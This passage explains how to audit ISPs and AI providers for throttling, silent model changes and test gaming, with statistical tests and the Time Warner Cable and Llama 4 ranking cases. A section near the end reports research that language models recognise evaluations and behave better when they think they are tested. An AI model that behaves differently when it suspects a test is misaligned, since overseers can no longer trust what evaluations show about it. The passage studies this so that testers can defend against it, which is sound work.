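Wehe can't determine whether a customer bought a plan that limits video, because the app can't get plan details from the phone. It also can't establish whether the customer understood the terms. A panel with verified plans, like the FCC's, could at least separate customers who had bought limited video from those who hadn't.

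The test can, however, check whether a stated term is accurate. Carriers treated video services differently, even though a plan that limits "video" to 480p implies that all video gets the same treatment. Across all providers, the study found 25 cases of throttling for YouTube and three for Vimeo. T-Mobile let Netflix send 7 megabytes at full speed before throttling began, but gave YouTube no such allowance. None of the prepaid plans the researchers bought named the video services it would slow. Sprint replied in October 2018 that it didn't "single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way", although Wehe users' tests had shown it throttling Skype video until the previous month. By the time the researchers got a Sprint SIM card in January 2019, Skype ran normally, but Sprint was still slowing particular video services.

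Throttling and the apps' own default settings both lowered video resolution. When the researchers used an encrypted connection to hide the traffic from the carriers, Netflix and YouTube generally played at higher resolution. But on their default phone settings, Netflix and Amazon often played video at a lower resolution than the network could carry. A measured limit of 1.5 Mbps therefore doesn't establish how much sharper a particular customer's film would have been without throttling.

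### Two questions about an AI endpoint

A customer of an AI endpoint may want to know whether it serves the model it names, or whether it has changed since last month. The answers can differ because a host could have served the same compressed copy since its first day, and the model behind an accurate name can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several model versions. Whether a provider announces such changes is separate from whether a test can detect them.

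To check whether an endpoint is running the published model, a tester compares its answers with answers from the published weights, run on the tester's own computers with the same settings. To check whether the endpoint has changed, the tester compares this month's answers with last month's. This second method also works for closed models.

In both cases the tester has to compare two collections of answers, since a model that chooses words partly at random rarely repeats itself. A common statistic for this is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source:

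MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the endpoint gives each answer as often as the reference does, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from chance variation.

### From raw answers to a verdict

Suppose a team is checking 20 hosts of one open-weight model. It asks for the name of a fruit, in one word, ten times from its own copy of the model and ten times from each host. These are the invented answers for one host:

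| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Team's copy | apple, apple, mango, apple, apple, apple, apple, mango, apple, apple |
| Host | mango, apple, mango, mango, mango, mango, apple, mango, mango, mango |

Let k be 1 if two answers are the same word and 0 otherwise. The team's eight apples and two mangoes form 90 ordered pairs, of which 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 match, so k averages 0.644. The host's two apples and eight mangoes give the same average. Pairing each of the team's answers with each of the host's gives 100 pairs, of which 8 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 32 match, an average of 0.32. The MMD is 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65.

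The team uses a permutation test to check whether chance could produce this result. It pools all 20 answers, divides them into two groups of ten in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD each time. If the host serves the same model, the MMD for the real grouping should be typical of the rest. Of the 184,756 possible groupings, 4,252 give an MMD at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.023.

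That would pass the usual 5% threshold if this were the only test. But with 20 honest hosts and independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one result falls below 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which the host's result doesn't meet.

The team should now collect new answers and leave out the first ten, because it picked this host based on them. Suppose 20 new answers from each source give 16 apples and 4 mangoes for the team's copy, and 4 apples and 16 mangoes for the host. The p-value is about 0.0004, so the team can report that the host's answers to this prompt don't match the published weights. It can then trace the cause by comparing hosts and settings.

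If the team had planned to test all 20 hosts every month for a year, the correction would cover 240 tests and the threshold would be about 0.0002. Even the second result would then not be significant, and the team would need still more answers.

### Tests of real endpoints

Unlike one-word answers, two paragraphs almost never match exactly, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) scores similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Its trials with known alterations used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It almost always detected a switch to a different model, but power was only about 75% for closely related models, such as two Llama models of different sizes.

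The researchers used this test to find that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. When they used three sets of prompts, they divided their 1% threshold by three. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, as the paper discloses. The team released its code and data so that others can check the result.

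A different distribution isn't necessarily a worse one. On programming problems, where the researchers could also score correctness, a larger MMD only moderately predicted a larger gap in accuracy; some endpoints gave different wrong answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports more serious limitations. When its researchers compressed smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model at reputable hosts, including Together AI, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results. This is a strong objection to treating a flag as proof that a host swapped the model, but a weaker one for a customer who wants the answers the published weights would give, because software that changes those answers matters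 to that customer too.

A tester who has the weights can also use a rank test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the reference copy, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the endpoint's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks reveal a difference. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the actions of AI agents, counting two responses as alike only if the agent chose the same tool in the same situation.

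### Cheaper alarms for change

Repeating such tests every hour would be expensive. The cheaper single-token test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities the endpoint reports for the most likely next tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The researchers therefore average each token's value separately for two periods, average the absolute differences between the periods across tokens, and use a permutation test to check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

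This doesn't work at most endpoints, because only 23% of those reached through the reseller OpenRouter revealed token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. With randomness set to its minimum, a model should always choose the most likely next token. For some prompts, though, two tokens are so nearly tied that the choice still varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The software finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. It found at least one among the first thousand prompts at 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

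The table compares the methods on open-weight models that the researchers altered by known amounts. The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last row comes from the later paper, which used more models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
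|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Nearly tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Hourly checks can produce many false alarms because each test has some chance of raising one. The token-probability study followed 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or roughly 375,000 hours, so an ordinary 5% test applied every hour would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, which they couldn't confirm. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details.

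The method with nearly tied prompts needs similar caution. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore combined five prompts where they could, and counted a change only if the pattern held for at least four days before and after. In 23 days they found eight such changes across 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

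Both methods can detect a single step of extra training, a change that customers might never notice. In one alarm in the earlier study, the probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text.

### What fixed questions showed about ChatGPT

A fixed set of questions costs more but can reveal what changed. For example, AI Watchman found GPT-4.1 refusing more texts about Israel. The best-known early study of this kind was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released in July 2023. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

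Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the study's test were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version still almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the scoring counted those marks as part of the program.

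The objection was right about ability. When a later version of the study included numbers that weren't prime, the fall was much smaller, from 84% to 51%. But the change in behaviour could still harm customers, because the new formatting would break software that ran the model's code automatically. A test should therefore include some questions where the correct answer is yes and some where it is no, and score the content of an answer separately from its format. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions, so it also wasn't evidence of a silent update.

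### Comparing two customers

The same pairing can test whether an AI company treats customers differently. The team sends the same question from two accounts at the same moment, in new conversations with the same settings. The accounts differ only in the feature under test, such as a free or paid subscription. The team should also run pairs of accounts with no intended difference. Like Glasnost's repeated transfers, these pairs measure chance variation, in this case how often answers disagree.

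Suppose 400 separate pairs of accounts, each with one free and one paid account, are used to test a chatbot, and both accounts in a pair ask the same medical question. In 30 pairs the chatbot refuses only the free account, and in 10 it refuses only the paid one. The other 360 pairs get matching results, so McNemar's test leaves them out. If the subscription made no difference, the 40 remaining pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. That is below the 1% threshold a team would need if it tested five features, such as subscription, stated age and location.

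Using one free and one paid account for all 400 questions would be much cheaper, but if only one account were in a trial of a new version, the team would mistake the trial's effect for an effect of the subscription.

A real difference may also have been an advertised part of the service, like video limited to 480p. AI companies openly sell better models to paying customers and may apply stricter filters to teenagers. The team should save the published terms on the day of the test so that it can tell advertised differences from undisclosed ones.

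Some features are harder to isolate because they appear in the question itself. Wehe could disguise a video without changing the size or timing of its packets, but a tester can't put a question into another dialect, or add that the user is 70, without changing what the model reads. A different answer may then be appropriate, since the right dose of a medicine can depend on age. For such features, the team needs clinicians to judge whether each difference is justified, without being told which answer went to which user.

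## Guarding against providers and systems that recognise the test

A paired test works only if the provider treats both accounts like those of ordinary customers. A provider that knows which households or accounts are being used for testing can improve the service for them alone, and the results will reflect a service that other customers don't get. New York's attorney general accused Time Warner Cable of doing this for households on the FCC's testing panel.

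### New York's allegations against Time Warner Cable

On 1 February 2017, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman sued Charter Communications, which had bought Time Warner Cable the year before (Fortune, *New York Sues Charter Over Internet Speeds*, 2017). The state had investigated for sixteen months and reviewed the company's internal documents, according to *Liar, Liar, ISP on Fire*. Most of the case concerned advertising, but part concerned the FCC's tests. Charter settled in 2018 without admitting wrongdoing, so the state's claims remain allegations.

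The state said the trouble began with old modems. In early 2013 the FCC's tests revealed that many of the modems Time Warner Cable leased to customers couldn't reliably reach even 20 Mbps, according to Judge Sherwood's (2018) summary of the complaint in *People v Charter Communications, Inc*. An Ars Technica article, reposted as MacSurfer's *Lipstick on a pig*, reports the state's claim that the company then assured the FCC it would replace all of these modems, starting with the panelists', and that the FCC left the poor results out of its report because of this assurance. The company told staff to give panelists "VIP treatment" but, the state alleged, broke its promise to everyone else. Almost 800,000 New Yorkers on plans of 20 Mbps or more had an inadequate modem for at least three months, according to Stop the Cap!'s *Internal Company Documents Suggest Time Warner Cable Intentionally Deceived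 Customers* (2017).

The company was also one of the access providers whose customers got slow speeds from Cogent. In June 2013 its head of strategy suggested in an email that the company might give Cogent more ports (connections between the two networks) during the month when the FCC collected data for its report. The executive wrote, "We just have to make it work temporarily." The email is evidence that the executive considered this, but it doesn't establish that the company did it.

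In July 2014 the same executive recommended setting customers' modems about 20% above the advertised speed, to push the company's scores past 100%. A company presentation from 2013 had already called this practice, known as over-provisioning, "lipstick on a pig". By 2016 the FCC's panel included about 800 Time Warner Cable customers, and the company also had its own panel of about 1,200 devices, which it had paid SamKnows to install in its network centres and its employees' homes. The state said that the company's panel helped it anticipate bad results before the FCC published them.

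The allegations differ in seriousness. If a company replaces panelists' modems first or adds capacity for one month, the results don't represent other customers or other months. Over-provisioning gives customers real extra speed, at least when their neighbourhood isn't congested. Running 1,200 test devices is a sensible way to monitor a network, and is a problem only if the company uses the devices' warnings to fix just the panelists' lines.

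In the state's most striking comparison, New York panelists who paid for 300 Mbps received 33–52% of that speed, according to Stop the Cap!'s *Time Warner Cable's Secret Scheme to Fool FCC's Broadband Speed Measurement Program* (2017), yet the company's published FCC scores averaged 100% or more in the two years before the suit. Some of this gap would have existed without any manipulation. As Sherwood noted from the complaint, the FCC's programme didn't comprehensively measure the 100, 200 and 300 Mbps plans throughout the period, so some slow results would have stayed out of the official score.

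Charter replied that the conduct predated its purchase of the company. According to International Business Times, its spokesperson also said the FCC's 2016 report had placed Charter among the highest-rated providers. The high rating is a weak defence when the dispute is about how companies obtained their ratings.

### What the Wall Street Journal found in 2019

*Your Internet Provider Likely Juiced Its Official Speed Scores* (Ramachandran, Rizzo and FitzGerald, 2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that several companies had influenced the FCC's results. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen executives, engineers and officials.

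SamKnows sent each provider a list of its testers' names so that the provider could confirm their plans. It also sent the dates of the official test. Providers received the list after recruitment, and the FCC says they don't find out who signs up when they email customers to recruit volunteers. For between $13,000 and $650,000 a year, providers could also buy a real-time view of test scores, which showed testers' states and regions but not their names. Engineers told the Journal that a company could use all this information to direct upgrades to the households being tested.

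Former Cablevision engineers said that after a bad result in 2011, the company made sure known testers had current modems and moved their neighbourhoods to the front of the queue for upgrades. Its scores improved within months, and the next year it led the rankings. A former senior executive denied that testers got special treatment. Cablevision was upgrading its whole network at the time, so no one can tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement reached other customers.

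The reporters also found that providers had persuaded the FCC to leave out unflattering data. The FCC dropped AT&T's DSL service from its 2018 report, and Walter Johnston, the official who had run the programme, told the Journal he "was not happy about that". AT&T answered that it no longer sold DSL and that the FCC's own policy should have excluded such obsolete plans. The FCC also dropped data from some days when a football game or an Apple software update had slowed the network, and it didn't always publish its reasons.

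Cox's case is harder to judge. Its 80/80 speed (the minimum that 80% of panelists got 80% of the time at peak hours) was 37% of the advertised speed. Cox blamed a congested link in Arizona, and the FCC moved the score from two main charts to a footnote, which added that the figure would have been 85% without the disputed tests. Cox and the FCC said that most of the tests had crossed this link, although it normally carried less than 3% of Cox's web traffic. If so, 37% was a poor estimate of what most customers experienced. But Cox shared responsibility for keeping the link large enough, and the FCC made the exception after everyone had seen the score, which is harder to defend than following a rule written before the test.

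The 2018 report excluded 27% of the panelists who took the tests, mostly because providers said those panelists weren't on popular plans. This figure alone proves little, since the FCC had always meant to study only popular plans. More seriously, the reporters found that the FCC depended on the providers to say which panelists qualified.

James Cannon, an engineering executive who had left Charter that year, said that providers could identify test traffic and speed it up. "I know that goes on," he told the Journal, and three other industry veterans agreed. Eight of the ten largest providers denied it, and the other two said they followed the FCC's code of conduct. Cannon and the others were well placed to know, but the article gives no measurements to support their claim. The evidence that companies influenced what the FCC published is much stronger, because FCC officials confirmed the AT&T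 and Cox exclusions.

SamKnows said that its checks would have prevented the companies' actions from changing the results. FCC officials knew of no attempt to favour testers, and pointed out that they published the raw data and that rival companies watched one another. Salon summarised the article under the headline *Major ISPs colluded with FCC to lie about their internet speeds*, which goes beyond what the reporters found. Some FCC officials were uncomfortable with the treatment of Cox's score. Henning Schulzrinne, a former FCC chief technology officer who later co-wrote the programme's retrospective, said he opposed leaving out congested periods because this obscured what customers experienced. These misgivings suggest that the FCC gave way to companies it needed rather than conspiring with them.

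### How an average hides slow connections

Suppose 70% of a provider's panelists get their full advertised speed in the evening and the other 30%, who live in congested neighbourhoods, get 60% of it. The mean is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88% of the advertised speed. The provider now raises every modem's limit by 20%. Households without congestion get 120%, while the others still get 60% because the shared line, not the modem, limits their speed. The mean rises to 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 60 = 102%. The provider can now advertise that it delivers more than it promises, although service in the congested neighbourhoods has not improved.

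The median, which the FCC used for its headline figure, would hide the slow households even more. It would be 120% even if they got nothing at all. The 80/80 speed can't be more than 60%, because only 70% of panelists ever exceed that, and no change to the fast households' modems can raise it. Another remedy is to count any result above the advertised speed as 100%, which brings the mean back to 88%.

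The state and Stop the Cap! both say the trick worked by offsetting slow results at busy times with fast ones at quiet times. This can't be the whole explanation, because the FCC's headline figures covered only peak hours. Within those hours, the offsetting fast results had to come from neighbourhoods or evenings with less traffic.

### The code of conduct and the control panel

The FCC's main protection was its *Code of Conduct* (2010). Companies that signed it promised to act in good faith and to do nothing intended to "enhance, degrade, or tamper with" a test result. A provider could still improve service for any class of customers, including panelists, if this was "consistent with normal business practices". It could also fix an individual panelist's line if the panelist asked or if it had learned of the fault from something other than the FCC's tests.

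The code's first weakness is that a breach depends on what the company intended. Upgrading a neighbourhood is normal business, and an outsider can't tell whether the company chose it because it was congested or because testers lived there. New York had evidence of intent only because it could demand emails, which nobody running a voluntary test can do. The exception for normal business practices is also broad, and the code sets no penalty. Jim Warner, a retired network engineer who advised the FCC, told the agency in 2015 that the code was "not much of a code of conduct". Even the plan to replace panelists' modems first would have been hard to call a breach at the time, because the FCC had accepted it.

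The second protection was a control panel. Burger and colleagues explain that SamKnows checked the official results against a separate set of devices and test servers outside the FCC's programme. This is a better defence because it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. If a provider favours traffic to the FCC's servers, whose addresses are public, the control servers should record lower speeds. Speeds should also be lower in the control homes if the provider gives known panelists better modems.

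A control panel can be small. The FCC's sampling error implied that speeds on one plan varied by about 14% of the average. With 50 panel homes and 50 control homes on that plan, the error in the difference between them is 14 × √(2/50), or 2.8 percentage points, so the comparison would reliably detect a gap of about 8 points. The comparison works only if the provider can't identify the control homes, and it can't detect over-provisioning or temporary extra capacity to Cogent, because those would raise the control homes' scores too. Burger and colleagues mention the control panel as a safeguard but give no results from it, so the public can't judge how well it worked.

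Publishing the raw data let anyone find results that the FCC had left out of a chart, so a determined reader might have recovered Cox's Arizona tests. But a home with a specially supplied modem looks normal in the raw data.

### Special versions on an AI ranking

AI companies can influence a public ranking without identifying any testers, because they choose which models to submit. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

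In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on LMArena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta hadn't released. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came in around 32nd. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, so it hadn't hidden the difference completely, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of the advertised ranking got a different model from the one that had earned it.

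Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons. It found that LMArena had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also warned that a ranked version was not guaranteed to match the one customers could use.

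Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points above the true value, and the highest of three about 8.5. New votes on the chosen version remove this inflation because they are independent of the luck that got it chosen. They don't remove any advantage from tuning the version to voters' tastes.

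LMArena replied that it published scores only for the versions companies released, that its policy on testing had been public for a year, and that a company that chose to test more versions wasn't treating its rivals unfairly. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary product development, in which a company tries several versions and sells the best, but it is less convincing for Llama 4, whose ranked version differed from the released one.

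Singh and colleagues also found that training on the site's data could improve a model's results. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Training on this data resembles over-provisioning, since the model gets better at what the test rewards, and customers may or may not benefit.

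Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking and had complained to LMArena about how seldom its model appeared. They disclosed this, and their main remedy, which is to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, would apply to Cohere too. They also suggest a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, although a company could still test many in succession.

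### Accounts and prompts that a provider recognises

An AI provider could also sell everyone the same product but serve testers better. It might identify them by a research institute's email address, by hundreds of questions arriving at regular intervals, or by the questions themselves. Some of the cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise. The single-token test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" every hour, which few customers do. Moonshot's check on other hosts uses a fixed set of prompts, which a host could also learn to recognise.

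A provider could favour these requests with one rule in its routing software. The rule could send them to an uncompressed copy of the model or allow longer answers, and it would cost far less than upgrading a neighbourhood's cable. Nobody has published evidence about an AI company comparable to New York's emails, so the concern so far rests on how easy this would be.

Some special treatment is open and useful. A developer may switch off its filters for a contracted evaluator to study the underlying model, or give a research group more capacity. Those running the tests should then describe the results as a test of that arrangement, not of the product that customers use.

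### Models that recognise a test

Even if a provider treats every account alike, its model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Clues can include invented company names or a chance to misbehave that seems too convenient. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether an AI agent will delete files to hide a mistake. It matters less for a plain question about a painkiller, which looks the same whether a tester or a parent asks it.

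In 2025, a group that included Apollo Research's chief executive mixed records of tests with records of real use and asked leading models to tell them apart. The best models did far better than chance, but not as well as people. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and that they were less likely to act deceptively when they did. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals that one of its models used to represent a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. By early 2026, the International AI Safety Report had concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

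The experiments that changed whether a model recognised the test are the strongest evidence, because they show that recognition affected its behaviour. A remark such as "this may be a test" is weaker evidence. The model might have behaved the same way without it, and a model that makes no such remark may still have detected cues that it was being tested.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios that it treats as tests and in 5% of those that it treats as real. If it recognises 60% of a laboratory's scenarios, the measured rate is

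0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

In real use, the model might mistake 10% of similar situations for tests. Its rate there would be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%, nearly twice the laboratory's figure. The real numbers are hard to measure, particularly the 5%, because the scenarios a model fails to recognise as tests may differ in other ways from the ones it recognises.

### Defences and their costs

No single defence works against all three problems. Unidentified accounts, for instance, do nothing about a model that recognises the wording of a test.

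| Defence | Special version on a ranking | Provider that recognises testers | Model that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real use | Little help | Helps if the provider looks for known prompts | Helps most |
| Unidentified accounts | Helps, if testers buy the public product | Helps most | No help |
| Changing test sets | Little help | Helps if the provider looks for known prompts | Helps a little |
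| Comparing tests with ordinary use | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the scenarios match |
| Publishing the spread of results | Little help | Helps if the favours reach only some testers | Little help |
| Penalties for deception | Helps | Helps | Helps only if the provider is responsible |

**Prompts from real use** look ordinary, but if volunteers donate them, careless removal of personal details can make them look artificial. A real message, such as half a sentence about a rash, is also harder to score than a benchmark question with an answer key. Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use, so testers of serious misconduct will always have to invent some scenarios.

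**Unidentified accounts** need ordinary email addresses, home internet connections and separate means of payment. The team in the earlier schedule needed 120 accounts, and keeping the provider from linking them would take more work than paying for them. The team should also send questions from each account at a believable pace, as in that schedule.

**Changing the test set** stops a provider from preparing for particular questions but makes monthly results harder to compare. A team with 1,000 questions could replace 250 each month and measure the change on the 750 that stay. It could also test every set on an open-weight model that it runs itself. If that unchanged model scores 4 points lower in June, the June questions are probably harder. Adjusting other models' scores by the same amount is only an approximate correction, since questions that are hard for one model may be easy for another.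 Chatbot Arena got new questions from its users every day, but this didn't prevent the trouble over Llama 4, which concerned the version that Meta submitted.

**A comparison with ordinary use** is the AI equivalent of the control panel. The team sends the same questions at the same times from accounts the provider knows and from accounts it doesn't, or compares answers to published questions with answers to new ones of the same kind. The invented results below come from 1,000 questions in each cell, all put to the same open-weight model.

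| | Published questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own computers | 90% correct | 88% correct |
| Host | 92% correct | 81% correct |

The team's copy scores 2 points lower on the new questions than on the published ones, while the host scores 11 points lower. Chance would rarely make these gaps differ by more than about 4 points, so the 9-point difference needs another explanation. Training on the published questions can't be the cause, because both copies use the same weights and would have benefited equally. The host may be favouring questions it recognises, or it may be cutting off long answers, which would lower its score on the new questions if they need longer answers. The team can test this by matching the two sets for answer length and then rewording the published questions without changing their meaning. If the host loses its extra advantage on the reworded questions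 but the team's copy scores as before, the host is probably recognising the text.

This comparison at least doubles the number of answers a team has to collect. It is also much less informative for closed models, because without a reference copy the team can't tell whether the provider recognises the questions or the developer trained the model on them.

**Publishing the spread** means reporting results for the worst-served accounts, regions and topics as well as the average. This costs more than reporting only the average because each group needs enough answers for its own estimate.

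**Penalties** can discourage deception that no measurement would catch, provided that someone can demand the company's documents. But they are slow: New York sued more than three years after the first email quoted in its suit. In a voluntary programme, penalties can also drive companies away. AT&T told the FCC in 2019 that it would stop cooperating with the SamKnows tests, and the satellite provider Viasat had already left after growing suspicious of its rivals' scores. The penalty therefore has to come from a law that applies whether or not the company takes part. The publisher of a ranking can respond more mildly, for example by removing a score or labelling it as belonging to a version that nobody can buy.

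### What counts as evidence of manipulation

The best evidence from measurement is a difference between the results of known and unknown testers that recurs with new accounts and new questions, when the team has assigned both at random. A difference that begins and ends with an announced test period is also strong evidence, if it doesn't appear for unidentified customers. Either would establish that the company treated testers differently, but not why. To establish the reason, an investigator needs a witness or internal messages, such as the 2014 email about raising scores. If the ranked version of a system differs from the one on sale, that is evidence of a misleading ranking, whatever the company intended.

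High scores aren't evidence that a provider is gaming the test. Viasat became suspicious when its competitor Hughes posted speeds above 160% of what Hughes advertised, but the FCC investigated and found no sign of tampering. A company can get such a score by advertising lower speeds than it expects to deliver. Rapid improvement after a bad report isn't evidence of gaming either, since one of the reasons for publishing is to prompt companies to improve, and neither is a gap between two tests that measure different parts of the service.

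Comcast raised speeds for many customers in September 2019, during an FCC test. The company said it had made annual increases in various months for 18 years and that the FCC's system adjusted for them. One such coincidence is weak evidence that a provider timed an upgrade to the test, but a long record can be informative. Suppose the official test takes up two months of each year and a provider has made nine annual upgrades. If the provider ignored the test when choosing dates, we would expect one or two upgrades in those months, and the chance of five or more would be less than 1%. Even if there were that many, an investigator should check whether the company already preferred to upgrade in autumn before the tests began, perhaps because students were signing up for new plans.

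## Checking what providers report about themselves

Outsiders can test a sample of a provider's service, but only the provider has records covering all of it. The FCC has therefore relied on providers' own filings to determine which American homes have broadband. Those filings also influence where public money for new networks goes. A provider can gain by overstating its coverage, because rivals usually can't get grants to build in places already counted as served.

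### One home could stand for a whole census block

On Form 477, providers listed the census blocks where they offered service. A census block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes population counts, and it can be a single city block or many square miles of farmland. A provider could list a block if it served, or could readily serve, at least one home or business there. If a cable line reached 4 of a block's 40 homes, the FCC counted all 40 as served.

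Some filings were false. A small New York company called BarrierFree reported fast service covering about 62 million people across eight states. In early 2019 the FCC announced that the number of Americans without 25/3 Mbps service had fallen to 19.4 million. After the campaign group Free Press noticed BarrierFree's claim, the FCC corrected the number to 21.3 million.

USTelecom, the telecom companies' trade group, measured the effect of the block rule in 2019 by mapping individual homes and businesses in Missouri and Virginia. In rural blocks that counted as served, as many as 38% of locations couldn't get service from the participating companies, though some may have had another provider. The result is more credible because it came from the industry that had filed the original data.

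Other researchers checked addresses on the web pages where providers tell shoppers whether service is available. BroadbandNow, a comparison site, did this by hand for more than 11,000 addresses in 2020 and estimated that 42 million Americans lacked broadband, about twice the FCC's number. Major, Teixeira and Mayer automated the method in *No WAN's Land* (2020). They queried nine large providers' pages about more than 19 million residential addresses in nine states and compared the answers with the FCC's data. The FCC's data overstated every provider's coverage, the speeds available to customers and their choice of providers. The overstatement was worse in rural and minority communities.

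A lookup page is also a provider's statement about itself, but the incentive is different because promising a shopper service the company can't deliver soon leads to a cancelled order. The pages are also sometimes wrong, for instance when a company's database spells a street name differently, so some addresses listed as unserved may have service.

The block rule is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The Connect America Fund paid telephone companies to bring service of at least 10 Mbps to rural addresses, and the companies certified which addresses they had reached. Manda and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access Inequities*, looked up 687,000 of these certified addresses in 15 states. After weighting the results to represent all the certified addresses in each area, they found that the companies offered service at only 55% of them,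 and at only 18% in the lowest state. Only 33% had service advertised at the required speed. The block rule can't explain these shortfalls, because the companies had certified each address individually.

### Filings for every location

Congress ordered a more detailed system in the Broadband DATA Act of March 2020. The FCC now maintains a list, called the Fabric, of every home and business that could have a broadband connection. Twice a year, providers report which of these locations they serve, with what technology and at what speed. They may include a home they haven't connected yet only if they could connect it within ten business days of a request, without charging to extend the network. The first public map based on these filings appeared in November 2022.

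Anyone can challenge the FCC's broadband map. A Fabric challenge disputes the map's list of locations, for example because a house is missing. An availability challenge disputes a provider's claim to serve a location. The provider then has 60 days to concede or dispute the challenge. If it disputes the challenge, the two sides have another 60 days to settle before the FCC decides. The FCC can also verify or audit a provider's claims on its own initiative and require the provider to produce evidence.

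By May 2023 the FCC had processed availability challenges for more than 4 million locations. It had resolved over three-quarters of them, and most of those led to a change in the map. The process corrected many errors, but its results don't measure how accurate the map was overall. Challengers pick the claims they think are wrong, so their success rate should be much higher than the error rate for the whole map.

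In *Red is Sus*, Nabi and colleagues (2024) built software to find doubtful claims that nobody had challenged. They trained it on about 750,000 observations of more than 900 providers, drawn from regulatory data and crowdsourced speed tests. Its accuracy score on new examples was above 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An auditor could use such software to decide where to look first, but would still have to investigate each claim.

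The filings are indispensable despite their faults, because only the provider knows where all its lines run. The FCC's last panel had 2,025 usable devices, while the national map has more than 100 million locations. An engineer also has to certify each filing, so a company that lies risks a penalty. But the penalties have been small. The FCC proposed a fine of $163,912 for BarrierFree. Jefferson County Cable, an Ohio provider that admitted overstating its coverage to keep rivals from getting grants, paid $10,000.

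### What the FCC changed in 2026

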